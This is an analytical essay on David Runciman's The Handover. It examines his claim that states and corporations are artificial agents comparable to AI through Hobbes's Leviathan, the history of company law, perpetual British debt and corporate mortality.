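# David Runciman's The Handover on states and corporations as the first artificial agents

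## The book and its idea of an artificial agent

David Runciman is a British historian of political thought. He taught politics at the University of Cambridge until 2024, when he resigned his professorship to work full-time on his podcast, *Past Present Future*. His research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor David Runciman*, covers theories of the state and of political representation, and the role of technology in democratic politics. *The Handover* brings these interests together. Profile Books published it in Britain in September 2023, and an American edition followed in November. The book has eight chapters, plus an introduction and a conclusion. Runciman had already compared states and companies with thinking machines in *States, corporations, thinking machines*, a talk he gave to AI researchers in 2017.

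In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that people have been building superhuman machines since the seventeenth century, in the form of states and corporations such as the UK, India, China, BP and Amazon. He spends the first three pages asking the reader to imagine such machines without saying what they are, so the passage reads like a forecast about artificial intelligence. People build the machines in their own image to make life go better, and come to rely on them even though the machines are far more powerful than their makers, who do not really understand how they work. People live longer and get richer, but the machines have no conscience, and nobody can be sure of keeping them under control. Runciman argues that states and corporations have already brought both benefits (less poverty and disease) and horrors (world wars, colonial exploitation, a damaged environment). He calls the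 change they helped to bring about the First Singularity, and thinks AI may bring a second.

Runciman uses "state" in the modern sense of a lasting public authority, distinct from both the people who run it and the people who live under it. Officials make laws, take on debts and wage wars in its name, so when a British prime minister leaves office, the country's debts and treaties stay in force. A corporation is a body that the law treats as one person, able to own property, owe money and sue apart from its members. If BP fails to pay a supplier, the supplier sues BP, not its shareholders. An agent is anything that can make things happen in the world. Runciman's artificial agents are things made by people that can act in their own right, whether or not they can think.

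### Acting without thinking

Runciman uses the example of a thermostat, which turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why, to distinguish the ability to act from the ability to think. Most people treat the two as one because they go together in a human being. If I buy a plane ticket that turns out to be invalid, I am the one the airline physically removes from the plane. The things people make can have one ability without the other. An algorithm, for example, can work through a problem without having a body of its own.

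Runciman also distinguishes body from mind in groups of people, using an exercise common in management training. A team has to cross a conference room without touching the carpet, which stands for a river full of sharks. A few sheets of paper serve as islands, but the gaps are too wide for anyone to cross alone. So the members help one another across and build staging posts, sometimes with special pebbles, until they have made a kind of bridge out of themselves. Runciman calls this a collective body. The team also has to settle on a plan. Somebody may take charge, or they may argue it out and vote, though a team that argues for too long runs out of time. Either way, they need a shared view of the problem for as long as the exercise lasts, which he calls a collective mind.

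In the training room, the people who make the plan also carry it out, but in other groups these are often different people. Runciman's starkest case is the gangs of slaves who, on his account, built the Egyptian pyramids. Their masters tied them together for their combined strength and gave them no part in any decision. (Egyptologists have disputed that the builders were slaves, but the argument only requires that there were forced labourers somewhere.) He sees the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar as a close case. They were not slaves in the classical sense, but they had no union, earned little and worked with scant regard for their safety, and nobody knows how many hundreds or thousands of them died. As he sees it, their employers treated them more like building materials than partners in a shared enterprise. The architects of such stadiums are the opposite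 case, because they do the thinking and leave the physical danger to others. So are many company boards, which try to make sure that other people are sacrificed when somebody has to be.

These examples show that a group can be strong without its members having any say in how others use that strength, but not that a group can act in its own right. A gang of forced labourers is a tool of its overseers, and Runciman needs an artificial agent to be more than a tool. He finds such an agent in the state, whose decisions have effects far beyond what an individual could bring about and whose machinery keeps working whoever is in charge.

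Runciman makes agency the common property of states, companies and AI, although intelligence is the more obvious candidate and plenty of people who draw the same comparison choose it. A 2020 podcast episode in which he discussed his idea with the technology writer Azeem Azhar was titled *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl also finds superintelligence "already all around us", in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. Even a sympathetic reviewer, Blake Smith, describes Runciman's states and corporations as "artificial intelligences" in *Cyborgs Old & New*. Runciman is more careful, writing that "the state is no smarter than the rest of us" while explaining the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. On the next page he adopts the view as his own and says that the state outdoes us in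 the consequences of what it does, not in thought.

Runciman has a political and a practical reason to be cautious about saying that groups have minds. The political reason is that anyone who claims a group has a mind of its own can silence its members by saying that the group thinks otherwise. The practical reason is that whether states have minds is an old and unsettled question. Runciman leaves it open in the introduction, where he wonders whether they have a mind, a will or just "a big, clunking fist". But states undoubtedly tax, borrow and go to war. Because he compares states with computer programs by what they do, he does not first have to show that either of them thinks.

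Agency in this sense is very common. If a thermostat has it, agency cannot be what makes a state formidable or dangerous, so the explanation has to be the state's scale and staying power. Runciman more or less accepts this when he says that the state's special power is "superagency". A harder problem is that he also talks of states taking decisions, and a decision looks a lot like a thought. His answer is that the deciding remains "recognisably human", for better and for worse, while the outcome is more than human. This position is coherent, but it is narrower than the talk of superhuman machines at the start of the book would suggest, and narrower than what he says in public. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis shortly after the book came out, he calls the state "just a bloody robot", whereas in the book he tries out the word "robot" for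 the state and then withdraws it.

### Aren't they just people?

The obvious objection to Runciman's comparison is that states and companies consist of human beings, while machines do not. In Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, the critic Steve Donoghue calls this its central flaw and accuses Runciman of overlooking it. Donoghue argues that states and corporations cannot exist apart from people, while AI increasingly operates independently of the people who made it.

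In the introduction, Runciman grants that the human component of states and corporations makes it "deeply counter-intuitive" to call them machines. But he argues that nobody can explain how they work, or how they came to dominate the world, by adding up what their members think and do. He thinks something else is going on, though he is unsure what to call it. He also warns that the more these bodies resemble us, the more closely we should look for the differences, or we will let them "off the hook" for the choices they make on our behalf.

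The introduction gives little detail on what this something else might be. The conversation with Lewis is more helpful. It took place days after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The people on the board could do this only because the company had an odd structure, in which a majority of six members was enough to remove him. Runciman says much the same of nuclear war. A president can start one by pressing a button only because an elaborate organisation is ready to carry out the launch. In both cases the power belongs to an arrangement of offices and rules, and individuals have it only through their place in that arrangement.

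This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a state is merely a lot of people. It does not refute Donoghue's point, because offices and rules have no effect unless people go along with them. The OpenAI affair also shows this, since Altman was back in his job within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Runciman concedes that institutions depend on people. Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover* quotes him as saying that humans "are the source of [the state's] ability to function", and in the introduction he allows that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human make-up. The likeness to AI is therefore partial. It may still be enough for his purpose, which is to warn about losing control, because people can lose control of an institution that is full of people.

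I find Donoghue's second complaint harder to answer on Runciman's behalf. Runciman says that we made states and corporations for our own convenience, to lead safer, healthier and happier lives. Donoghue asks what corporation was ever created for that. Founders generally want to make money. Any gain in health or safety for everybody else may be real, but it is a by-product, and calling it the purpose makes the history sound more benevolent and more deliberate than it was.

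### What "artificial" means

In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a hostile review for the *New Statesman*, Oliver Eagleton (2023) complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and appears to use it interchangeably with "collective" or "supra-individual". Eagleton thinks this matters because, if any rational organisation of people counts as artificial and whatever is artificial is inhuman, attempts to make the state more responsive to people's needs look hopeless from the start.

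Eagleton is right that Runciman doesn't define "artificial", at least in the introduction and the opening of chapter 1. Runciman writes of artificial versions of ourselves, artificial bodies, artificial minds and artificial life without saying what the adjective adds. But his usual meaning is clear enough from the context. He keeps returning to the language of building, and he cites "made not born" as the standard description of automata, machines that move by themselves. On this reading, artificial things are things that people have made, and he is interested in those made to do what human beings do.

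"Artificial" cannot mean the same as "collective" in the book, because many of the artificial things Runciman discusses are not groups, from the thermostat to the android in the film *Ex Machina*. There are also groups that he does not regard as artificial. Eagleton himself quotes a later passage in which crowds "form and disperse naturally, much like groups of animals". Still, the charge that the two words mean the same has some basis in the text. After the river exercise and the example of the Qatar architects, Runciman remarks that groups are like "other artificial versions of human beings". The word "other" implies that every group he has just discussed is artificial, including the trainees on the carpet, and here "artificial" does seem to mean little more than "collective".

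The more serious problem is Runciman's move from "made" to "inhuman". Towards the end of the introduction he says flatly that states, corporations and AIs are inhuman and we are not. But people also make village councils and trade unions, and nobody would conclude from this alone that such bodies are alien to their members or beyond their control. If large states and companies are, the reason must lie in their size or in how they work, and Runciman has to show it case by case. He does not treat them as beyond reform, despite Eagleton's fears. He told Lewis that rewiring a corporation is "very, very political" but easier than changing human behaviour, and that whether such powers do good or harm depends on how we design the institutions that control them.

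The American historian Jill Lepore applies the word "artificial" to a much more recent kind of state in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which came out in August 2026. In *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, an interview with Scientific American, she defines the Artificial State as both a fantasy and something now under construction, in which machines owned by corporations govern people who never consented to it. She dates the era to the start of the twenty-first century and excludes census tabulating machines and social security numbers, which she regards as simply how modern governments work. She thinks the artificial state is replacing the liberal nation-state, whereas Runciman thinks the nation-state was always artificial. Her view of companies is closer to his, since she endorses the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that the ruthless robot of the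 apocalypse stories is really the modern corporation. According to *人造国家*, a Chinese review of her book (俞, 2026), Lepore goes back, as Runciman does, to the "artificial man" that Hobbes described in 1651, and she presents the rule of networked computers as a new Leviathan.

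## Hobbes's Leviathan: the state as an artificial person

Runciman takes his model of an artificial agent from *Leviathan*, which Thomas Hobbes published in 1651, two years after the end of the English Civil War. The Thirty Years War had ended in 1648. Runciman calls it the worst conflict Europe had seen until then, and religion drove much of the killing. Hobbes wanted to know how people who cannot agree about God, or about who should rule them, can live together in peace.

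Hobbes's argument starts from life without government, which he calls the condition of mere nature. Everyone has an equal right to do whatever they think will keep them alive, including striking first at a neighbour who may be dangerous. Fear is enough to turn this into war, even if nobody is wicked. Quentin Skinner (1999) describes Hobbes's solution in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*. People must stop exercising these rights separately and transfer them to a sovereign, who will exercise them on everyone's behalf.

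### One voice for a multitude

Hobbes presents this transfer as a covenant, or agreement, between each person and every other. In effect, each promises the others to give up the "Right of Governing my selfe" and to let the same man or assembly act for him, provided they all do the same. Mónica Brito Vieira, in *Making Up and Making Real*, points out that Hobbes introduces this promise with the words "as if". He is spelling out what people commit to when they live under a state, not describing a meeting that once took place.

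Subjects make the covenant with one another, not with the ruler, so the ruler has promised them nothing and cannot break it. They give the ruler authority, which for Hobbes means they accept in advance that what he does on their behalf counts as their own action. A subject who complains of an injury from the sovereign is therefore complaining of something "whereof he himselfe is Author".

A crowd of people who agree on very little can reach a decision because they all authorise the same representative. Hobbes explains this in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan*. A multitude has no will of its own, but it becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it. Its unity is "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented", so the subjects can go on disagreeing.

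This was an answer to writers who supported Parliament, such as Henry Parker. They had argued in the 1640s that the people as a body had set up the king and could therefore take back their consent. According to Skinner, Hobbes agreed that all lawful government rests on consent, but he denied that the people had been a body before they had a sovereign to represent them. There had only been individuals, and each of them had given up the right to interfere. Hobbes thus used his opponents' theory of consent to defend absolute rule.

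Runciman regards this kind of representation as *Leviathan*'s great innovation. The New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2022) contrasts Runciman's Hobbes with Machiavelli, who thought that endless conflict between the elite and the people kept a republic free. Hobbes replaced that contest with a single state that represents everybody.

### The watch and the artificial man

Hobbes opens the introduction to Leviathan by comparing living things with machines. Life, he says, is only a motion of limbs that begins from some part inside. A watch also moves itself, by springs and wheels, so he suggests that it has an artificial life. On this view the heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. Human skill can go further than watches and imitate human beings, as it does in making the state. The state is "but an Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than the natural man it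 exists to protect.

Runciman notices that Hobbes compares people to machines as much as machines to people. If the human body is already a kind of mechanism, there is nothing miraculous about building the state as another mechanism on the same pattern.

Runciman first describes the state as "a kind of robot" made of human parts, like Frankenstein's monster, except that these parts are alive and join in willingly. ("Willingly" needs some care, since Hobbes also thought that people who submitted to a conqueror out of fear had given valid consent.) Runciman then gives up the description, because people can see and touch a robot or a watch, but nobody has ever seen Leviathan. The giant made of small human figures at the front of Hobbes's book is only a picture. Runciman still keeps the idea of a mechanism, because the state has parts that work together and, like any machine, it can break down.

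An algorithm seems a better comparison because, like the state, it can't be touched. Runciman gives the example of a recipe, which you can't eat, though you can eat what it produces. The state, similarly, should produce safer, healthier and happier people. Parts of Hobbes fit this well, such as the rules in Chapter 16 for getting a single decision out of a divided assembly. The voice of the majority counts as the voice of all, an assembly with an even number of members may be "mute", and a body in which every member has a veto is no representative. But a recipe specifies what the cook should do, whereas Hobbes's rules settle only whose decision counts. They leave its content to the sovereign, who may use everyone's strength "as he shall think expedient".

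Runciman also considers whether the state might be an artificial intelligence, as the historian of science George Dyson came close to suggesting in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). Runciman quotes Dyson's description of Leviathan as "a diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", more like the computer networks of the twenty-first century than the self-contained machines of the twentieth. The state would be a sort of neural network, combining people's thoughts into something greater than their sum. Runciman likes the idea but rejects it, because Hobbes never describes the state as a thinking machine or says that it has an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought that people were usually stupider in groups, with crowds rioting and parliaments encouraging posturing.

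Runciman's denial is a little too sweeping. Soon after mentioning the watch, Hobbes lists "an artificiall Reason and Will" among the parts of his artificial man and identifies it with equity and the laws. Skinner quotes a later passage in which "the Reason of this our Artificiall Man the Common-wealth" makes law. Still, the sovereign does the reasoning, which counts as the state's but does not come from a mind that emerges from many minds. In *The Elements of Law*, an earlier work that Brito Vieira quotes, Hobbes says that a body politic is a fictitious body with a fictitious will.

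The covenant is also hard to reconcile with Dyson's reading. A network pools what its parts contribute, whereas Hobbes's subjects agree to replace their own judgement with somebody else's. Anything like pooling happens only when the sovereign is an assembly, and then only among its members. So Runciman is right to see Leviathan as an agent whose power lies in its consequences.

### A fool in charge

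If the state does not depend on superior intelligence, it should be able to survive a stupid ruler. Hobbes preferred monarchy, and Runciman observes that the inbreeding of royal families made a dim heir a real possibility. Hobbes thought the risk worth taking, because even a fool's decision settles the matter, while a war over who should decide can last for decades. Runciman concludes that fools can make the state work as well as clever people can, so long as someone is in charge.

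Hobbes sets a lower limit on how incapable a ruler can be. If the crown passes to a child, or to someone who cannot tell good from evil, he has a guardian govern in the heir's name. He also says that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Brito Vieira similarly argues that people will keep playing their part only while they find the state credible, which requires the sovereign to keep them safe. The state can therefore withstand a good deal of stupidity in its ruler, but it fails if that ruler lets the country slide back into civil war.

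Runciman gives up the idea of the state as a robot in chapter 1, but he returns to it in his conversation with Lewis, where he says of *Leviathan* that "the very first line of the book says the state is a robot". He immediately adds that Hobbes's word was "automaton". But the first sentence of Hobbes's introduction is about an artificial animal, the automata in the second sentence are things like watches, and the state appears only in the fifth, as an artificial man. Runciman also tells Lewis that Hobbes calls the state a decision-making machine, but that phrase is Runciman's own, and it brings back some of the thinking he takes trouble to remove in chapter 1.

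Runciman also says that such a state has no feelings and no beliefs, not even about God. This makes Hobbes sound more modern than he was. Hobbes gave the sovereign the right to decide how subjects worship in public and what doctrines they may teach, so his state has whatever public religion its sovereign prescribes. In the same conversation, Runciman praises the American state for being impersonal and calls Donald Trump dangerous for "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine". A Hobbesian monarchy has no protection against this, because the monarch's will is the will of the state.

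### The bridge and its overseer

The state has neither a body nor a mind of its own, so it is not obvious how it can make laws or declare war. As Skinner notes, Hobbes says that the state can act only through its representative, and that without a sovereign it is "but a word, without substance". To explain how the state can act through someone else, Hobbes turns to the theatre. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask, and Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of somebody, or something, else.

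Hobbes calls someone who speaks for himself a natural person and someone who speaks for another an artificial person. An attorney, for example, is an artificial person when he appears for a client. In Hobbes's terms, the attorney is the actor and the client is the author. If the attorney makes an agreement within his instructions, it binds the client as if the client had made it. If the attorney only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds him alone.

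Hobbes extends this to things that cannot authorise anyone, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge. He later wrote, in *De Homine* (1658), that even an inanimate thing can own property and go to court if somebody represents it. Suppose that a landowner appoints an overseer to look after a bridge, and the overseer hires a mason to mend an arch. The overseer acts in the bridge's name, not his own, even though the bridge has agreed to nothing. His authority comes from the landowner, who is therefore bound by the contract. If the overseer buys himself a horse in the name of the bridge, the landowner owes the horse dealer nothing, because the overseer had no authority to buy it.

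A king who signs a treaty is much like the overseer. He signs because the state cannot, but the treaty belongs to the state and is not his private promise. His subjects are like the landowner, since they authorised him and will have to pay if the treaty is expensive. But when the king buys a horse for his own pleasure, he acts only for himself. Laurens van Apeldoorn, in *On the person and office of the sovereign in Hobbes' Leviathan*, traces this distinction between what sovereigns do on their own account and what they do as representatives of the state.

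The comparison has limits. Unlike a bridge without an overseer, a state without a sovereign does not exist. Hobbes's subjects also place no limits on what the sovereign may do, whereas a landowner can restrict an overseer.

Runciman draws on the theatrical origin of the word "person". The mask and the human being behind it, he writes, together form "a powerful artificial creature" that is more than either of them. The king can bind millions of people only by acting for the state, which cannot sign anything itself. This is a good description of how a state acts, but Runciman attributes too much of it to Hobbes. He says that Hobbes called the state an "artificial person" because it can act in its own right. Marko Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, finds that in *Leviathan* Hobbes compares the state to an artificial man, but never to an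 artificial person. By the definition in chapter 16, the artificial person is the king.

The words "in its own right" are a bigger problem, because a thing that can act only through a representative does not act in its own right, at least not in the way a thermostat does. *Hobbes and the Personality of the State* similarly argues that many other scholars have read a modern idea of corporate agency back into Hobbes. It seems fairer to say that Hobbes explains how people can attribute actions to a state, and that Runciman builds the idea of an artificial agent on this explanation.

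### Whose acts are they?

Hobbes never says exactly what kind of person the state is, and his readers disagree. Skinner calls it "purely artificial", meaning that, like a bridge, it can neither act for itself nor authorise anyone to act for it. But he denies that it is a fiction, because the state really does make a law when its sovereign makes one, whereas an audience only pretends that Agamemnon is speaking when an actor plays him. Skinner thinks the subjects have the right to authorise the sovereign because they created the state, much as a mother in the state of nature has authority over the child she bears.

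In a reply published in 2000, quoted at length in *Hobbes on Persona, Personation, and Representation* (Simendić 2011), Runciman argued that the state is a person by fiction. For Runciman, representation by fiction is the representation of anything that cannot take responsibility for itself, including states and bridges. The fiction is that such things "truly are persons". People treat the state as if it could answer for what its representatives do, and this has real effects, such as wars and taxes. According to Brito Vieira, Skinner has since accepted Runciman's view.

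Chapter 16 itself contains a serious objection to this view. Hobbes says that things like bridges "cannot be personated before there be some state of civil government", since it takes a government to secure the rights of owners who can appoint overseers. The state cannot depend on a government in this way, because the covenant is supposed to create the government. Runciman had seen the difficulty in a 1997 book, which Simendić also quotes. He wrote there that the state was not strictly a fictitious person in Hobbes's terms, because such persons need an owner or governor before anyone can represent them.

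Later critics reject the idea that Hobbes's state is a person by fiction. Johan Olsthoorn (2021), in *Leviathan Inc.*, argues that the sovereign represents each subject individually, with that subject's real authority, and that the state is one person only because all the subjects share a representative. Simendić argues that Hobbes used "by fiction" to describe how an audience regards a representative's words, not to pick out a special class of persons, and that Hobbes dropped the phrase from the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668. Simendić's later paper adds that the state includes the flesh-and-blood multitude as well as the single person that represents its unity.

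Brito Vieira defends the view that Hobbes's state is a person by fiction. She accepts that the state cannot owe its personality to civil law, and traces it instead to people's natural ability to represent themselves and to the law of nature that requires them to keep their covenants. She also argues that the two kinds of representation are compatible, because Hobbes calls the sovereign the representative "of all and every one of the Multitude", which she takes to mean that the sovereign represents each subject truly and all of them together by fiction. Her reading accounts for more of Hobbes's wording than its rivals do. Its weakness is that Hobbes never describes a fiction of this kind that could exist before there was a government.

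The disagreement affects how much of *The Handover* can rest on Hobbes. Suppose a government starts an unjust war. If Olsthoorn is right, the sovereign acted for each subject directly, and the war is theirs. If Runciman is right, the war belongs to the state, which has no mind and so cannot intend or regret it, and the subjects answer for it as the landowner answers for the bridge. The subjects bear the burden of the war in either case. But Runciman's comparison with AI requires something besides the people and their rulers that could escape human control, and only his reading of Hobbes provides it.

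Runciman writes in his introduction that if the world ends in a nuclear war or an environmental collapse, "it won't really be us who did it", but states and corporations. Hobbes would not have accepted this conclusion. He devised his theory to stop subjects from resisting their rulers, and it makes every subject the author of what the sovereign does. Subjects therefore cannot shift the blame to the state, and each "ought not to accuse any man but himselfe".

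## What is new in modern states and corporations

Hobbes's account of representation would fit many institutions older than the modern state. Roman consuls made treaties in the name of the Roman people, and a medieval bishop acted for a diocese that existed before him and would outlast him. Runciman therefore has to explain why these older bodies were not artificial agents of the modern kind. His main answer is replicability, meaning that people can copy the modern forms from one place to another and the copies work. He also stresses how long states and corporations last and how impersonal they are.

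### Copying a state

Runciman thinks that modern states have less in common with Rome than with smart machines, though he accepts that older institutions were formidable. The Catholic Church has existed for two thousand years, and Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today. He compares the link between ancient and modern states to that between a twentieth-century mainframe computer and a deep-learning algorithm, where there is some connection but the differences matter more. Before modern times, he argues, it was very hard to transplant a way of organising collective life. Now there seems to be a blueprint that suits very different countries. Denmark and South Korea must have something in common to be so prosperous, he says, "given how few other attributes they share".

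Donoghue quotes this passage in Open Letters Review and calls it "startlingly stupid", without explaining why. Its obvious weakness is that two successes are not enough to establish what caused them. North Korea also has ministries, courts and an army, and it shares a language and most of its history with the South. So a modern state may be easy to set up and still serve its people badly. Runciman partly admits this when he says copying is "enticingly" easy and that many people have underestimated the difficulty. But he also says these organisations can work regardless of the people and places involved, which is much too strong if "work" means making a country rich.

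Eagleton disputes both sides of the contrast between old and new institutions. He says feudalism also spread across large parts of the globe, so not every pre-modern institution was unique. He also argues that colonialism, conflict and revolution formed the British and Bolivian states in different ways, so they are not copies of one design.

Feudalism is a weaker counter-example than it looks, because many medieval historians doubt that it was ever a single system and regard the word as a later label for various arrangements about land and military service. Similar arrangements can also arise in distant places without copying. Roman town charters are a better example. Late in the first century, Roman officials gave several towns in southern Spain charters with almost identical wording, some of which survive on bronze tablets. According to La Vie des idées (2023), the political scientist Anna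 Grzymala-Busse argues that European monarchs adopted the "distinctive administrative solutions" of the popes when they built their own states. If she is right, the modern state is partly the result of people transplanting institutions long before the seventeenth century.

Eagleton's point about Bolivia is compatible with replicability, since a form of state can be copied whether conquerors impose it or revolutionaries choose it. But it does weaken Runciman's description of the spread of modern states as "mechanical reproduction", because a form imposed by an occupying army spreads by force rather than because it works anywhere. Modern states therefore seem to differ from pre-modern ones only in degree. The case for a sharper break is stronger for corporations, because we can date the change in the law.

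### From royal charter to registration

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on the last day of 1600, and the Dutch Republic chartered its rival in 1602. Both were joint-stock companies, with capital divided into shares that could change hands while the business went on. The English investors at first paid for one voyage at a time and divided the proceeds when the ships came home. The Dutch company kept its investors' money, so a shareholder who wanted to leave had to find a buyer. This permanent capital allowed it to build forts and warehouses that would take many years to pay for themselves. The English company adopted permanent capital in 1657.

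Nobody could simply copy these companies, because each depended on a charter that gave it its own privileges. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, passed during the speculation in South Sea Company shares, prohibited businesses from acting as corporations with transferable shares unless they had a charter or an Act of Parliament. Parliament repealed it in 1825, but founders still needed official permission to incorporate. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let them incorporate by registering the right documents. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 then allowed many of these companies to limit shareholders' losses to what they had invested or promised to invest.

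*Salomon v Salomon* (1897) shows how far the law went in treating companies as separate persons. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. His wife and five of his children held one share each. When the company failed, the liquidator argued that it was only Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled that the company was a separate person and its debts were not his, because the founders had done what the statute required. The judges did not ask whether there was a real group of people behind it.

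By the end of the nineteenth century, a family could set up a corporation with some paperwork. This is much closer to mechanical reproduction than anything in the history of the state. Eagleton makes fun of Runciman for placing the start of the modern age in "the 17th, 18th, or 19th century", but in the introduction Runciman assigns the modern state to the seventeenth century and the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth. The dates he gives for the corporation are reasonable if replicability is the test, since it would include the companies registered after 1844 and exclude the East India companies.

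The new company law soon spread abroad. British India adopted versions of it in the 1850s and 1860s. Japan, which was never a colony, drew heavily on German law for its commercial code of 1899. It then imposed its law on Korea, which it ruled from 1910 to 1945, and South Korea kept the Japanese code until it adopted its own in the early 1960s. As Runciman suspects, then, some of what South Korea shares with Denmark came from a European blueprint, but that blueprint reached Korea through Japanese colonial rule, as Eagleton would expect.

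### Worms with armies

Hobbes was hostile to corporations, which he called lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man". The bodies he had in mind included self-governing towns. The remark comes in a chapter on what weakens a state, just after a complaint about towns rich enough to raise an army, and London had helped Parliament to defeat the king. Bryan Appleyard, who quotes the line in his review of Runciman, *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), takes it instead as a warning about companies such as Google and Meta.

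The fear fits the East India companies fairly well, since both had soldiers, fought wars and minted coins. The English company governed much of India until 1858, when the British government took over after a major rebellion. In his conversation with Lewis, Runciman says that even the most powerful companies today have neither an army nor a currency. He says that when Facebook planned a currency called Libra, the US Treasury immediately stopped it.

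Facebook announced a digital currency, Libra, in 2019, but the project, by then renamed, ended in early 2022 after long resistance from regulators. Private firms do issue digital tokens worth a dollar each, but these are promises to pay in the state's money. The Wagner Group, a Russian military company, did have an army, which marched towards Moscow in June 2023. But the Russian state had been paying for it, and Wagner's leader died two months later. So Runciman's point that modern corporations lack their own money and armies holds. Corporations have become less like states since the seventeenth century, and they multiplied once they were no longer governments in their own right.

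In *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*, the Irish politician writes that corporations rely on a legal framework that states create, and that their activities are very limited compared with a state's. A company is an artificial agent only where a state recognises it as one.

### Debts that outlive the borrower

Runciman tells Lewis that states and corporations can follow through on decisions in a way that individuals cannot, and that companies can invest for the long term. Someone who lends to a king has to worry that the king will die and his heir will not repay the loan, but a state does not die of old age. Long life alone cannot be what sets modern institutions apart, since the Church is older than they are.

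In 2015 the British government finished paying off its undated bonds, which had no fixed repayment date. They paid interest until the government redeemed them, and investors who wanted their capital back sooner had to sell. The UK government's *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015) traces some of this debt to the eighteenth century. One part originated with the South Sea Company, whose stock had become a liability of the state after the crash of 1720. Another part began with borrowing in 1752 and later helped pay for the Napoleonic and Crimean wars and the abolition of slavery.

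The sums come from a press notice, the Debt Management Office's *Redemption of 2¾% Annuities, 2½% Annuities, 2½% Consolidated Stock* (2015). The eight bonds were worth about £2.59 billion in all. The last four, worth £381.5 million, were due for repayment on 5 July 2015. Most of the debt was much newer than the announcement suggests. Three-quarters of the total was War Loan, a legacy of the First World War, and more than half of the final batch was a stock the government offered in October 1946.

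Britain had £161.2 million of its 2½% Consolidated Stock left to repay in 2015. A family that had held £100 of it for the previous century would have received £2.50 a year, or £250 altogether, and then its £100 back. During that century nineteen people served as prime minister, the country fought in two world wars and the British Empire came to an end. No individual borrower could have promised to pay for that long, which strongly supports Runciman's view of the state as an artificial agent.

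The borrower could also partly rewrite this promise. The £100 bought far less in 2015 than in 1915, because prices had risen many times over in a currency that the state controls. The terms of three of the bonds did not allow the government to redeem them, as the notes to the *Finance Act 2015* explain. Nineteenth-century legislation had provided for Parliament to redeem them, but for two of them the conditions could no longer be met, so Parliament passed a new law. When the Debt Management Office announced the repayment of another of the eight bonds, it said that the money would come from its general programme of debt sales, which meant borrowing from new lenders to repay the old ones.

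A state's commitments last only as long as its leaders accept that they have inherited them, and other states have broken such promises outright. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, and many French families who had lent to Russia lost their savings.

Most companies do not last long. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 firms listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counts a firm as dead when the firm stops reporting sales under its own name, and finds that about half of any group of firms die within ten years. At that rate, three-quarters are gone after twenty years and only about one in a thousand is left after a century. The real number of very old firms is probably higher, because this constant rate fits the longest lives less well. Small businesses last no longer. The Office for National Statistics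 reports that 38.4 per cent of UK businesses that started in 2019 were still active five years later, though that figure includes sole traders as well as companies.

Although this seems to count against the idea that corporations are superhumanly durable, two details in the study by Daepp and colleagues support Runciman. First, a listed company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depends on its age. This suggests that companies don't wear out as people do, which is close to Runciman's description of the state as free of natural decay. Second, 45 per cent of the disappearances were mergers or acquisitions, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8 per cent. A company that absorbs another usually takes on its debts and contracts too, so a firm's obligations can outlast it.

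Limited liability protects a company's owners if it goes bankrupt. When Salomon's company failed, its ordinary creditors got nothing, and they could not pursue him for the money. Because a company is legally separate from its founders, they can set up one that makes commitments beyond their lifetimes without being personally liable for them.

### Bad rulers and no conscience

Runciman thinks we are lucky to live under impersonal institutions. He tells Lewis that politics based on personal power is "inefficient and corrupt and dangerous", whereas American presidents come and go and the machine carries on. Hobbes asked only that the state survive a foolish monarch. An impersonal state should also limit the damage a wicked one can do, because officials follow rules rather than the ruler's moods. For example, a citizen who applies for a pension does not need to be friends with the official who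 approves it.

Runciman sees the same thing in technology companies. They start with founders who break rules, then acquire boards and investors, and end up with "very boring Harvard MBAs". His example is Apple, where Steve Jobs was succeeded by Tim Cook, whose MBA is actually from Duke. Runciman is unsure whether Elon Musk will be an exception and keep running Tesla as a personal fiefdom. Musk would not be the only one. Runciman himself describes how Mark Zuckerberg overruled Peter Thiel, who had advised him to sell Facebook for a billion dollars, and Zuckerberg still controls the company through shares with extra votes.

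These cases suggest that people have to build and defend impersonality, and that a state or company can lose it. Runciman's alarm about Donald Trump implies the same. If one president can make the American state serve his own will, it was impersonal only because earlier presidents and officials had kept it that way.

The same quality has a drawback, since an official who ignores who you are may also ignore what you need. Smith writes of the "terrible indifference" with which states and corporations often seem to treat human concerns, and thinks this helps explain the appeal of charismatic politicians. Appleyard quotes the eighteenth-century lawyer Edward Thurlow, who said that corporations have "neither bodies to be kicked, nor souls to be damned" and so do as they like. Runciman had written along similar lines in *How Democracy Ends* (2018). An extract in The Economist's *The death of democracy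 and birth of an unknown beast* describes the modern world as full of "immensely powerful, unthinking machines".

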